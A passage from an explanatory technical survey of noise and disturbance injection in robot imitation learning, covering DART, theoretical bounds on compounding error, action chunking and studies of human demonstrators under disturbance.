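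A trained network used as the expert may also give poor labels in states it never encountered during training. DAgger takes the learner into such states more often than DART does, so DAgger may have performed worse here than it would have with a more reliable expert.

### Grasping in a cupboard with human experts

The test with people used a Toyota Human Support Robot (HSR), a mobile robot with one arm. Using camera images, the robot had to push aside food boxes and bottles in a cupboard until it could reach a bottle of mustard. The four people who served as experts had experience with robots but not with imitation learning.

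Each person first gave 10 demonstrations without noise, which all methods shared. DART calculated its noise once, from these demonstrations. The person then gave 30 more demonstrations for each of three methods, so every policy trained on 40. The order of the methods varied between people to balance out practice and fatigue. The researchers tested the policies on 20 starting arrangements. A human judge, who did not know which method had produced the policy, decided whether the way to the bottle was clear.

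| Method | Noise variance, relative to the estimate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | no noise | 49% |
| DART, "α = 3" | 3 times | 79% |
| DART, "α = 6" | 6 times | 72% |

The labels "α = 3" and "α = 6" are shorthand for multiples of the estimated error, so the first corresponds to the tripling in the worked example, where α itself was 15. (The paper's formula for the stronger setting also has a 3 in it, apparently a misprint.)

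The 62% performance increase reported in the paper is relative to behaviour cloning's success rate. In absolute terms, success rose by 30 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with 39, 63 and 58 successes in 80 runs per method, 20 for each person's policy. If so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between behaviour cloning and the better DART setting, although four people are a small sample of human experts.

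The difference between the two DART settings is much less certain, at about five runs in 80. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise was "potentially too high for the human supervisor", but they did not measure effort or ask people how hard the task felt. In his dissertation, Laskey reports that the three methods yielded similar amounts of data and that the policies had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, and he concludes that the noise did not affect data quality. This supports the view that the gain came from less covariate shift, but it makes difficulty for the supervisor a less likely explanation for the weaker result at "α = 6". Strong noise may also have led people into states that the robot seldom reached by itself, or the difference may be due to chance.

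The study did not test the unscaled noise used in simulation, or unfitted noise of the same strength. It therefore shows that people can give useful demonstrations under noise, but not whether fitting the noise to the robot's errors contributed to the gain.

It did not include DAgger either. In an earlier experiment that Laskey describes, ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of its neighbours. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, against about 40% for DAgger. For DAgger, the students had to label the robot's actions afterwards from a video. When five of them tried to reproduce their own earlier movements this way, the match was poor, with a correlation of 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. DART avoids this problem because people control the robot directly and see the effect of each correction.

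### Making a bed

*Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART* (Laskey, Powers and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to a task with a different kind of recovery. An HSR had to pull a sheet over a half-size bed. One network selected where to grasp the sheet, and a standard motion planner moved the arm. A second network then determined from the result whether the robot should try again or go to the other side of the bed.

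The researchers injected noise only into the choice of grasp point. They estimated its shape from 10 demonstrations without noise and scaled it to an error of about 30 pixels. They knew this error from previous experiments, so they didn't have to guess α. The noise was wider horizontally than vertically, probably because the corner of the sheet varied more in that direction.

The displaced grasps often failed, and the person had to try again. Failed attempts rose from 2 without noise to 27 with it, and a demonstration took 30 seconds longer on average. The sheet still covered 98% of the bed at the end of the demonstrations, so the noise did not make the finished beds worse.

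The extra failures mainly helped the network that decided whether to try again. With only two failures in its training data, it made few errors on the expert's demonstrations but many more when the robot worked by itself, tending to classify a bad grasp as a success. With 27, it had more examples of what a failed grasp looks like. These examples are recovery data in a broad sense, because they teach the robot when to repeat a step rather than how to steer back. A person could perhaps have produced similar examples by grasping the sheet badly on purpose.

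After 50 demonstrations, the researchers tested each policy ten times on a bare sheet and ten times with unfamiliar objects, such as toys, lying on it. On the bare sheet, the robot covered 98% of the bed with DART and 92% with behaviour cloning. With objects on the bed, it covered 95% and 78%. For the test with objects, a caption in the paper instead gives 76% for behaviour cloning, and the group's blog post from the same month gives 97% for DART and 63% for behaviour cloning. DART is ahead in every version, but its lead with objects on the bed ranges from 17 to 34 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

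The researchers chose DART for this task partly because a robot that executes a bad policy may hit its surroundings. The paper reports no counts of collisions or injuries for any of the DART experiments, either during data collection or afterwards. The closest measure of safety is the reward in the simulated tasks, which is lower when a fall ends the run. The paper calls the policies trained with isotropic noise "unsafe" but gives no separate figure to support this. Researchers who later measured collisions directly used DART as a baseline for methods that deliberately steer the expert towards danger.

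## Fixed noise in a single round: the 2025 theory and its tests

DART needs several rounds of training because it estimates the noise from the robot's errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that one round is enough if the engineer picks a noise level in advance and collects some demonstrations with noise and some without. Their work builds on a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that in some systems no training method can make up for a lack of recoveries in the demonstrations.

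### Two systems that look the same

In the T²ε bound from the DAgger paper, ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's. That makes sense for a choice between left and right, but a policy that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly, so ε is practically 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measure the size of the errors instead, and ask how much they grow when the policy runs by itself.

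Their central construction is a pair of systems that produce identical demonstrations. The state has two components, p and q, and so does the action. With one choice of the free parameter, the systems are:

- System 1: p(t+1) = 1.125p + 0.1875q + u₁ and q(t+1) = −0.1875p + 0.75q + u₂
- System 2: p(t+1) = −0.969p + 0.1875q + u₁ and q(t+1) = 0.75q + u₂

Both systems are open-loop stable, so p and q decay to zero if the robot does nothing. In the demonstrations p is always 0, so the expert applies u₁ = −0.1875q and u₂ = 0 in both systems.

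In system 1, a positive p pushes q down, and the lower q then pulls p back. The expert's action cancels the effect of q on p, so a policy that copies it removes this natural correction. The expert compensates by also applying −1.125p, but this term never appears in the demonstrations. In system 2, the right correction is +0.969p. A policy that applies the wrong correction more than doubles p at every step. The best compromise lets p grow by about 4.7% per step in both systems, or almost a hundredfold in 100 steps. A tiny error in p is enough to start this growth, and the full construction creates this error by starting some runs in a region where the expert's action is harder to learn.

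In the resulting theorem, the error in operation over T steps can be 1.05ᵀ times the error on the expert's states, up to a constant and a ceiling. The result applies to every training method that uses only the recordings, including reinforcement learning on recorded data. It assumes a simple policy, one that responds smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. If the system is not open-loop stable, the factor is 2ᵀ and the result holds for every kind of policy, so ten steps can multiply an error by about a thousand.

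The theorems prove only that such worst-case systems exist, and a particular robot may not be one of them. They also assume that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. Someone who knew that the robot was system 1 could rule out policies that make it unstable. Still, the construction shows that validation error can be misleading. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on it, the error in operation rose during training while the validation error fell, and purely random actions did better than any of the learned policies.

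One disturbed demonstration would be enough to tell the two systems apart, because a push moves p away from 0 and the expert has to respond. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that if the expert's states are spread widely enough in every direction, behaviour cloning's error grows only in proportion to T, not exponentially. But this result applies to experts whose normal behaviour is already that varied. An engineer usually wants the robot to copy a smooth, undisturbed expert, and needs the noise only for training.

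### The procedure and its guarantee

Zhang and colleagues analyse this procedure:

1. The engineer chooses the number of demonstrations n, the noise level σ and the share α of demonstrations that will have no noise.
2. The expert gives αn demonstrations without noise.
3. In the remaining demonstrations, the computer adds σz to every action, where z is a random draw from a ball of radius 1, and records the clean label.
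4. A policy trains on all the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.

(One passage in the paper swaps the two shares. In the main theorem each is one half, so it makes no difference there.)

The first assumption is that the expert can recover. Zhang and colleagues express this as incremental stability, which compares two runs of the same system. If the runs start in states x and x′ and receive different extra inputs, the distance between them after t steps must be at most

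Cρᵗ × (initial distance) + C × (sum of the differences in input, each multiplied by ρ once for every step since it occurred),

with C at least 1 and ρ between 0 and 1. The expert in the linear example satisfies this with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, since it halves every offset. The condition applies to the system under the expert's control. The system may be unstable when left alone, and nothing guarantees in advance that the learned policy will be stable.

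The controllability Gramian is a matrix that adds up the effects of all past pushes on the robot's present state. Multiplying it by the variance of the pushes gives roughly the covariance of the robot's deviations from its undisturbed path. In the linear example, the Gramian is the number 1 + 0.5² + 0.25² + …, or 4/3. With pushes of variance 0.01, the deviations have a variance of 0.0133, which corresponds to the standard deviation of 0.115 found earlier.

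A policy's errors and the injected noise both enter the system through the robot's actions, so the noise spreads the data most in the directions where errors grow most. For example, random steering and steering errors can both move a car sideways or turn it, but neither lifts it off the road. This is why the noise doesn't need to cover every direction in the state space, and why Zhang and colleagues see no need to shape it as DART does. The argument doesn't extend to outside disturbances, such as a person shoving the robot, which may move it in directions that its own actions rarely do.

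The remaining assumptions are that the noise is bounded and that the dynamics, the expert and the learned policy are all smooth. Smooth means here that their slopes change only gradually. If σ is also below a limit that depends on this smoothness, then Theorem 2 gives

trajectory error ≤ constant × (T / σ²) × error on the demonstrations.

The trajectory error is the sum of squared differences between the expert's and the policy's states and actions, capped at 1 per step, when both start from the same state and run without noise. The error on the right side of the bound is the squared action error on new demonstrations from the same half-and-half mixture. The bound grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially, and more noise improves it within the permitted range.

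The bound also implies that if the expert always stays at least a distance δ from the failure set, with δ no larger than 1, the probability that the policy ever enters that set is at most the trajectory error divided by δ². With a trajectory error of 0.01 and a clearance of 0.5, this probability is at most 4%. But engineers can rarely calculate this limit for a real robot, because the constant in the theorem depends on properties of the system that are rarely known.

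The limit on σ has the same problem. In a refined version of the proof, one of the limits shrinks with the thirteenth power of 1 − ρ. If an expert removes a tenth of each deviation per step instead of half, this limit falls to less than a billionth of its previous value, other things being equal. It disappears for a perfectly linear system. The theorem is therefore good evidence about why noise helps, but it doesn't help in choosing how much to add.

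The refined version also treats undisturbed and disturbed demonstrations separately. It does not multiply the error on undisturbed demonstrations by T. Disturbed demonstrations matter only through the probability that the policy's squared error exceeds a threshold of about σ². Once there are enough of them to keep the errors below this threshold, adding more should make little difference.

### Why some demonstrations stay undisturbed

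Noise moves the data away from the path the trained robot should follow, which biases what the robot learns if the expert's policy is curved. Suppose the expert in the linear example applies u = −0.7x + x² instead of −0.7x, and the learner can only fit a straight line. If the noise spreads the offsets symmetrically around 0 with variance v, the best-fitting line is u = −0.7x + v. At x = 0, the expert does nothing, but the robot applies v. With v = 0.0133, as before, the robot comes to rest at an offset of about 0.027 instead of 0. Doubling the noise level quadruples both v and the resting offset.

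If half of the data are undisturbed and stay at x = 0, the average of x² halves, and so does the false action. A learner that can fit a curve can remove the false action completely.

But a flexible learner isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues show this with an expert that returns to 0 in a single step and then stays there. With noise, the state after each step is the latest random push. When the action has many components, nearly all pushes are close to the maximum length, so the recordings may contain no state near 0. A learner can then match the expert in every recorded state and still have a bump in its policy at 0, where the finished robot will spend nearly all its time. The bump has to fit inside a region of about size σ, so its height can be at most proportional to Cσ², where C is the limit on the policy's curvature. A bump of that height makes the squared trajectory error at least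 a constant times C²σ⁴. A single undisturbed demonstration would expose the bump, because it would include the state 0.

This lower bound holds with a probability of about 1 − n × e^(−√d), where n is the number of demonstrations and d is the number of action components. With 100 demonstrations and six components, this value is negative, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound holds in any dimension if every push has exactly the same length, as in the experiments. But most experts need several steps to recover, so successive pushes add up and some states probably end up near the centre anyway.

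When all the demonstrations are noisy, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound with two terms, one proportional to the error divided by σ² and one proportional to σ², so the choice of σ has to balance them. The best σ therefore shrinks as the policy improves, much as DART's noise does. Adding undisturbed demonstrations removes the second term, so σ can be as large as the system's smoothness allows.

### Tests on HalfCheetah and Humanoid

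Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated bodies in runs of 300 steps, using networks trained by reinforcement learning as the experts. They also ran a smaller test of noise on a robot arm that hangs up a tool.

| Setting | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise levels σ | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Undisturbed share | 50% | 50% | 50% |
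| Policies trained per setting | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Test runs | 100 | 100 | 50 per policy |

DAgger and DART received the same number of demonstrations, split into five rounds. On HalfCheetah, stronger noise gave higher rewards, and with enough noise the single round matched both DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, fixed noise worked reliably, while DAgger and DART could fall behind. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DAgger's poor early policies and to DART shaping its noise too aggressively. They left the error bars out of the Humanoid plot for clarity, so readers can't easily judge how certain the difference is. In Laskey and colleagues' own test on a Humanoid, DART had matched DAgger.

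The comparison favours fixed noise in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues tried several noise levels and collected new demonstrations for each, while DART finds its level as it collects the data. An engineer who doesn't know a good fixed level in advance would also have to try several, and would then need more than one round of data collection.

In the simulated Humanoid task, a run ends when the body falls, so they set a crude upper limit on the noise by raising it until the expert completed only 80% of the possible steps. This loses some data in simulation, but it would make a real humanoid fall many times.

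Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of undisturbed demonstrations on HalfCheetah from 0 to 100%, at σ = 0.5. A mixture helped, but the exact share made little difference once there were enough disturbed demonstrations. This fits the refined bound. It also suggests that the drift from noisy data is small on this task, even though that drift is the theoretical reason for mixing.

The choice of label mattered far more. In the test described at the start, where training on executed actions was catastrophic, every demonstration was noisy, so there was no undisturbed data to reduce the effect. The guarantees from reinforcement learning that favour noisy labels compare the probabilities that two policies assign to an action, and these have a useful density only if the policy is random. But these guarantees apply to copying the noisy expert, while the engineer wants to copy the undisturbed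 one. For flexible policies, they also worsen faster as σ shrinks.

### Why isotropic noise failed in the DART paper

These tests used isotropic noise, which had performed badly in the DART paper. The two results are compatible because the amounts of noise were very different.

Zhang and colleagues define σ as the length of the whole push, so the trace of the noise covariance is σ² regardless of how many components the action has. Laskey and colleagues gave every component a standard deviation of 1, so the trace equals the number of components. On HalfCheetah, their trace was 6, compared with at most 1 for Zhang and colleagues. On Humanoid, it was 17, at least 272 times Zhang and colleagues' maximum of 0.0625.

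The mix of disturbed and undisturbed data may have contributed. DART can add noise to every demonstration, and without undisturbed data the drift bound grows with σ⁴, so six times the variance means 36 times the squared error. But the share of undisturbed data mattered so little on HalfCheetah that the noise level is the more likely explanation. With a standard deviation of 1, a typical push is about as large as the strongest action HalfCheetah can take, so the expert may have been unable to recover.

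The two papers suggest that isotropic noise is good enough on these bodies if its level is roughly right. That level probably depends on the expert as well as the body. Zhang and colleagues' Humanoid expert already lost a fifth of its steps at a trace of 0.0625, whereas in the older study randomly oriented noise with a trace of 0.5 worked about as well as DART.

### When action chunking is enough

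Action chunking means predicting a short sequence of actions and executing several of them before observing again. Between observations, the robot can't make a mistake worse by reacting wrongly to it. It also can't correct the mistake, which is why control engineers usually avoid executing actions this way.

A robot whose offset x follows x(t+1) = 0.9x + u is open-loop stable, but a policy that wrongly applies u = 0.3x can make the offset grow. If the policy observes x at every step, the offset grows by 20% each time and reaches 4.3 times its original size after eight steps. The result is different if the policy plans eight actions at once, using a model with the wrong sign, x(t+1) = −0.9x + u. In this model, each offset shrinks to 0.6 times its size and changes sign, so the planned actions are 0.3x, −0.18x, 0.108x and so on. The real offset first rises to 1.2 times its original size but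 falls to about half its original size after eight steps, because the planned actions soon become too small to matter and the robot is stable without them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for every open-loop stable system, as long as the policy is stable in the model it plans with, even if that model is wrong. The chunks can be short because the required length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants.

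A test of action chunking used the construction by Simchowitz and colleagues, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. All policies had a training error of one in a million or less. Those that observed the state at every step still had exponential error, and longer chunks reduced it. The policies predicted several actions without an explicit model of the robot, so chunking can help even when the theorem's conditions are not strictly met.

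Tool hanging, from the robomimic benchmark for robot arms, is a more realistic test. The expert was a trained policy that always took the same action in the same state, and the learner received the full state. This ruled out two common explanations for why chunking works: that it helps with hidden information, or with demonstrations that solve a task in different ways. Policies trained on 100 successful demonstrations did much better when they executed a few actions at a time instead of one. Predicting more actions without executing them helped far less. Success fell when the chunks became too long; a chunk of 32 actions lasts about a second and a half without a new observation.

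Chunking suits the robot arm because a fast low-level controller moves the gripper to the positions the policy outputs, so small errors fade without the policy correcting them. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and executing chunks there worked very badly. In an unstable system such as the linear example, an error of 0.01 that arises just after an observation grows to 0.043 in eight steps, before the policy can respond.

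Combining noise injection with chunking helped on tool hanging with 50 demonstrations. But long chunks undo part of the benefit, because they include recoveries from later pushes, which the policy can't predict. In the linear example with noise, the expert's next action is exactly −0.7x, which the learner can predict. The action after that also depends on a push that hasn't happened yet, which gives it an unpredictable scatter with a standard deviation of 0.07. Clean labels don't prevent this, because the expert really did respond to the push.

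*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested noise injection with a scripted expert whose actions depended on more than the current state, and measured how success varied with chunk length, the number of actions executed between observations. If long chunks help mainly by limiting compounding error, shorter chunks might be sufficient with noisy demonstrations. Noise improved success in some settings but produced no clear shift towards shorter chunks. The paper does not treat this as a clean test, because the recordings contained traces of the injected noise, which could obscure what the expert was trying to do.

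### Contact and dexterous tasks

Smoothness is the assumption that robots violate most often. Zhang and colleagues mention model-predictive control, where the expert replans at each step and may switch abruptly between plans. Contact can make the dynamics similarly abrupt. A peg that is slightly off centre may slide into its hole or catch on the rim, and a millimetre can decide which. Because the drift bound depends on the smoothness constant, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the assumption is partly fundamental. They expect the results to extend to piecewise smooth systems, but they haven't proved it. Noise can evidently help outside the theorem's conditions, since it helped on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, which run on feet that hit the ground.

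They also doubt that isotropic noise is suitable for highly dexterous robots. A push that barely affects an arm moving through free space may make a hand drop what it is holding. DART's noise can differ between action components, so it might work better here, but none of these experiments tested that.

The experiments used no human experts. The theorem assumes that the expert can recover, and this assumption has to be checked when the expert is a person.

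## Human demonstrators under disturbance: coverage against demonstration quality

Unlike an expert program, which can respond to thousands of pushes without tiring, a person may take a different route each time, do some demonstrations badly, or fail to finish because a push came at a delicate moment. When this happens, disturbance widens coverage but lowers demonstration quality, meaning how well and how consistently the recorded actions accomplish the task. Since 2021, Takamitsu Matsubara's group at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan has adapted DART to address several of these problems.

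### Noise in the system and noise in the person

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, provide useful terms for the conflict between coverage and demonstration quality. They consider a dataset good if the policy trained on it visits the same states as the expert. Action divergence is the difference between the learned policy's actions and the expert's in the same state. It tends to be high when the expert's actions are too inconsistent to learn from. Transition diversity is the variety of next states that can follow the same state and action. It comes from the system, for example from a slippery surface.

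Belkhale and colleagues prove that over H steps the difference between the two sets of visited states, measured as a KL divergence, is at most

(1/H) × sum over all steps t of (H − t) × (action divergence at step t),

where t starts at 0 and the action divergence is an average over the states the learned policy visits. In a run of 100 steps, the same divergence counts 100 times as much at the first step as at the last, because an early mismatch affects every state that follows.

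Transition diversity spreads the expert's states, which helps until the data become too thin. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Belkhale and colleagues estimate the probability that the robot's next state lies within a distance ε of at least one of N recorded next states as

1 − (1 − erf(ε / 2σ)ᵈ)ᴺ.

Here d is the number of state components, and erf(ε / 2σ) is the probability that two random draws differ by less than ε in one component. With two components, ten recorded transitions and σ equal to ε, the result is about 96%. Tripling σ reduces it to 30%, and raising it to 97% then takes about 100 transitions. The formula somewhat overstates coverage because it treats the N comparisons as independent. More data can therefore make up for more noise, but a person can give only a limited number of demonstrations.

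Belkhale and colleagues then compared the two kinds of noise, using scripted experts in two simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a robot arm had to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a peg. System noise changed what happened after the expert's action, while policy noise changed the action itself. The researchers matched the noise levels so that both kinds spread the expert's states equally.

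With large datasets (1,000 demonstrations for the point task and 200 for the nut task), system noise generally raised success, although success on the nut task fell once the noise exceeded 0.3. Policy noise did moderately worse than the matching system noise, but a little of it still helped. With small datasets (10 and 50 demonstrations), system noise brought success close to that of the large datasets. Policy noise did much worse, and its results varied widely, because a learner cannot average out the noise from so few examples.

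System noise has the same effect as disturbance injection with clean labels, and policy noise has the same effect as training on the executed actions, so this comparison agrees with the clean-label experiments on HalfCheetah. But if a disturbance makes a person hesitate or overcorrect, the clean labels include those errors. Injected noise can therefore increase both transition diversity and action divergence when the expert is human.

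System noise may also make up for some of the inconsistency it causes. On the obstacle task, a fixed amount of system noise made the trained policies much less sensitive to policy noise, with both 10 and 1,000 demonstrations.

The evidence from real people is harder to interpret. Belkhale and colleagues examined recordings of people doing the nut task, grouped by skill. Policies trained on the most proficient group's demonstrations succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 2% for the worst group's, though the proficient dataset was also twice as large as the others. Demonstrations averaged 150 steps in the most proficient group and 350 in the worst. Action variance in similar states did not follow the order of skill and was lowest in the worst group. The researchers suspect that their measure misses larger differences in approach, such as gripping different parts of the nut. None of these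 demonstrations involved injected noise, so they don't show whether disturbance makes people slower or less consistent.

*Geometric Entropy* (2026) measures the variety of trajectory shapes in a dataset and reports an inverted-U trend, which it uses to judge whether the dataset needs more or less variety. The trend is consistent with the rise and fall that Belkhale and colleagues found on the nut task, although it concerns variety from any source.

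### When several actions are right

People often have more than one good way to do a task. Suppose an expert clears two boxes off a table, starting with the left box (action −1) half the time and the right box (action +1) the other half. A policy that can predict only one action per state will predict the average, 0, and reach neither box. DART would measure an error of 1 and inject noise with a standard deviation of 1, even though the expert made no mistakes.

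*Bayesian Disturbance Injection* avoids this by letting the policy hold several predictions for the same state. The policy is a mixture of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an action for each state together with the uncertainty of that prediction, and each one in the mixture can represent one way of doing the task. After each round of demonstrations, the computer

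1. calculates for every recorded action the probability that it belongs to each Gaussian process, mainly from its distance to that process's prediction;
2. refits each process, giving more weight to the actions that probably belong to it, and repeats both steps until the results settle;
3. adjusts the noise level and the settings of the processes to make the recorded actions as likely as possible;
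4. returns to step 1 until nothing changes much, then uses the new noise level for the next demonstrations.

The noise variance is close to the average squared distance between an action and the process it belongs to. In the example, one process learns −1 and the other +1, so the distances and the noise both shrink towards 0. The engineer sets only an upper limit on the number of processes, which was five in the experiments. Under the model's assumptions, each process takes a share of the data left over by the ones before it, so unneeded processes get almost none.

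The simulated test was a version of the box task, with a controller as the expert and two demonstrations in each of five rounds. Over 100 tests, the new method achieved 92% of the expert's score, while the same kind of policy trained without noise achieved 58%. With three boxes in random positions and up to ten rounds, the figures were 90% and 71%. Policies limited to one action per state scored about 0, and the noise calculated for them became too large.

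One person then taught a real UR3 robot arm to sweep office supplies off a table, giving ten demonstrations for each method. The success rates again come from 100 tests:

| Policy | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| One action per state | 7% | 18% |
| Several actions per state | 51% | 91% |

Noise added 40 percentage points when the policy could represent the person's choices but only 11 when it could not. The paper also claims improved control safety, based on the lower noise level rather than a count of collisions.

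### Demonstrations of uneven quality

A policy also ends up between two actions when one is worse than the other. Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement*, using an excavator that had to strip soil from an area in three scoops. The right depth was about 1 m, and digging less than 0.5 m deep left work to be redone.

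Their method gives each demonstration a weight w that depends on how much soil it moved. The weight applies to the training of the policy and to DART's estimate of the noise, which becomes

Σ̂ = average over all recorded steps of w × (r − a)(r − a)ᵀ.

As before, a is the expert's intended action and r the policy's prediction. (The paper calls the quantity behind the weight a cost in one place and the task achievement in another, but better demonstrations are clearly meant to count for more.)

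Suppose a good demonstration contains the action 1.0 and a poor one the action 0.4 in the same state. With equal weights, the best single prediction is 0.7, which is off by 0.3 in both cases, so DART would inject noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the good demonstration has a weight of 0.9 and the poor one 0.1, the prediction moves to 0.94 and the standard deviation falls to 0.18. Weighting therefore brings the robot's action closer to the good demonstration and reduces the noise in the next round.

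In simulation, a controller gave one good and one poor demonstration in each of ten rounds. Without weights, DART's noise grew from round to round, and the excavator swung about and drifted during the demonstrations. With weights, the noise levelled off and the trained policy came close to the best demonstrations. DART also reached that level when the researchers removed all poor demonstrations, but more slowly, because it had only half the data.

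Two people repeated the experiment using joysticks to control a small-scale excavator, with plastic beads instead of soil. They gave two demonstrations in each of five rounds, and the researchers tested each final policy three times. For both people, the weighted method did significantly better than behaviour cloning and unweighted DART, and it matched the best demonstrations.

Both people had instructions to perform one demonstration in each pair poorly. The experiment therefore shows how the method handles uneven quality, but not how much unevenness injected noise would cause. The weights also apply to whole demonstrations. If a strong push makes an operator lose half a scoop of soil, the whole demonstration has less influence, including the recovery from that push, even if the recovery was skilful.

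### Less noise where people are careful

The methods described so far use the same noise level everywhere in a round of demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Risk Sensitivity for Enriching Imitation Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the same group (Oh, 2024), points out that a push that hardly matters in open space may cause a collision in a narrow gap. People slow down in narrow gaps to be more accurate, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off, and Oh uses this slowing as a sign of where the noise should be weaker.

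The method extends *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* with another Gaussian process, g, which estimates the logarithm of the noise variance in each state s:

σ²(s) = e^g(s).

The noise variance is expressed as an exponential, which keeps it positive. If a person moves through a gap slowly and precisely in every demonstration, the recorded actions lie close to the policy's predictions, so the estimated noise there is small. In open space, the actions vary more, so the estimate is larger. Estimating the noise this way requires no map of the obstacles. In a simulated task with openings 2 cm wide for an object about 1.5 cm across, the noise near an opening fell to about 23% of the uniform level.

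Oh tested the method on a UR5e robot arm in three tasks. A person had to sweep two gears off an open table, reach one of two shafts between obstacles, or insert a shaft into a hole with 1 mm of clearance. Four people with robotics experience practised the controls and then repeated the insertion task. A demonstration failed if the robot collided or ran out of time. All three methods in the table allow several actions per state. A dash means Oh stopped training because more than five demonstrations had failed in one round.

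| | No noise | Uniform noise | State-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping: successful demonstrations | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sweeping: gears cleared by the policy | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Reaching: successful demonstrations | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reaching: successful policy runs | 7 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insertion: successful demonstrations | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
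| Insertion: successful policy runs | 5 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insertion, four people: successful demonstrations | 40 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Insertion, four people: successful policy runs | 16 of 40 | – | 38 of 40 |

On the open table, uniform noise worked as well as state-dependent noise, but in the narrow spaces people could hardly finish a demonstration with uniform noise. The difference between 2 and 40 successes in 40 attempts is too large to be due to chance, and it is the clearest measurement in this line of work of noise preventing people from doing a task. It is a less exact measure of safety because the failures include both collisions and timeouts.

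Oh argues that weaker uniform noise would not have solved the problem, because the demonstrations would then have covered too few of the robot's errors. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test weaker uniform noise. The uniform noise may have been so harmful partly because the method set it too high.

The approach also depends on the demonstrator's judgement. Oh points out that a person in a hurry may move fast even where precision matters, and that guaranteeing that the robot avoids collisions would require sensors that measure the surroundings. Because the noise is weak near obstacles, the data contain few recoveries from there. The robot managed without them when its starting position varied by up to 5 mm in each direction, but the tests did not include larger errors at the edge of the hole. The computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so twice as much data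 takes about eight times as long to process.

### Operator burden

In *Disturbance Injection under Partial Automation*, Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce how much work people have to do under disturbance. Their operators control the robot only when the task requires judgement, such as digging into a pile of soil. For routine movements, such as carrying the soil across, the operators press a button and a fixed program takes over. The robot learns one policy for the manual actions and another for switching between modes, so it can eventually do both without the operator.

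The computer injects noise only into the manual actions. Tahara and colleagues chose not to disturb the switches because they expected that frequent mode changes would increase the operator's mental load and might lead to dangerous mistakes. They did not test this.

The computer sets the noise level by averaging the squared action error over the steps that the learned switching policy would treat as manual. If that policy picks the wrong mode, its action can be far from the operator's, which raises the noise level. A simpler version uses the operator's own choice of mode and ignores these mistakes. In simulation, it set the noise too low and failed more often.

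The simulated tasks, which used controllers as operators, also showed why long tasks are difficult for DART. DART's performance fell when the number of objects a robot arm had to move rose from one to three. Its single policy made large errors, which led to strong noise that made the data sparser and the errors harder to reduce.

Three people then taught a UR5e arm with a bucket to fill an area with plastic beads. For each method, they gave three demonstrations in each of five rounds, and the researchers tested each person's policy five times. A run succeeded if the beads covered more than 85% of the area. The operators rated mental demand and frustration from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

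| | Partial automation, full method | Partial automation, simpler noise estimate | Partial automation, no noise | DART, all manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Frustration | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Manual steps | 158 | 143 | 149 | 296 |
| Success | 87% | 40% | 13% | 7% |

The success rates are consistent with 13, 6, 2 and 1 successful runs out of 15. DART, which had worked well in the cupboard experiment, almost never succeeded on this longer task. The full method nearly halved the number of manual steps compared with DART. Automation alone does not explain the full method's success rate, because the same automation without noise succeeded in only about two of the 15 runs.

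The workload ratings come from just three people. Tahara and colleagues report a significant difference in mental demand between the full method and DART, but the only significant difference they report in frustration is between DART and partial automation without noise. DART's operators did twice as much manual work and probably also dealt with stronger noise, and the paper mentions both as possible reasons for the higher ratings. The user study can't separate the effects of manual work and noise because it had no group that worked entirely by hand without noise.

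Comparing partial automation with and without noise gives the best estimate of how much the noise itself burdens operators. Mental demand was the same on average, and frustration was about one point higher with noise. This fits Codevilla and colleagues' description of steering against strong noise as exhausting, but with three operators the difference may be due to chance.

The disturbed bed-making demonstrations took longer, but people had to repeat failed grasps, so the extra time does not show that they also moved more slowly. The idea that noise makes people less consistent is still mostly conjecture. In the cupboard experiment, noise made little difference to the policies' errors on held-out demonstrations, which suggests that people's actions were about as predictable with noise as without it. A more direct test would compare the same person's clean labels in matching states with and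 without noise, but none of these studies reports that comparison.

People may also give better demonstrations if they know which of their movements the robot can use. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, studied this without injecting any disturbance. Their participants demonstrated tasks with a hand-held gripper and no robot, so they could easily move faster than the robot could follow. The gripper's handle vibrated when a movement exceeded the robot's speed or pose limits, and a colour-coded display afterwards showed which parts the robot could reproduce. The training also gave infeasible movements less weight. With 15 participants and two tasks, the policies performed more than 3.2 times as well as those trained without the feedback. Takahashi and colleagues point out that discarding infeasible data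 can leave too little to learn from, whereas feedback lets people correct their movements during the demonstration.

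## Steering the expert towards collisions: SAFE-GIL and MPC-SafeGIL

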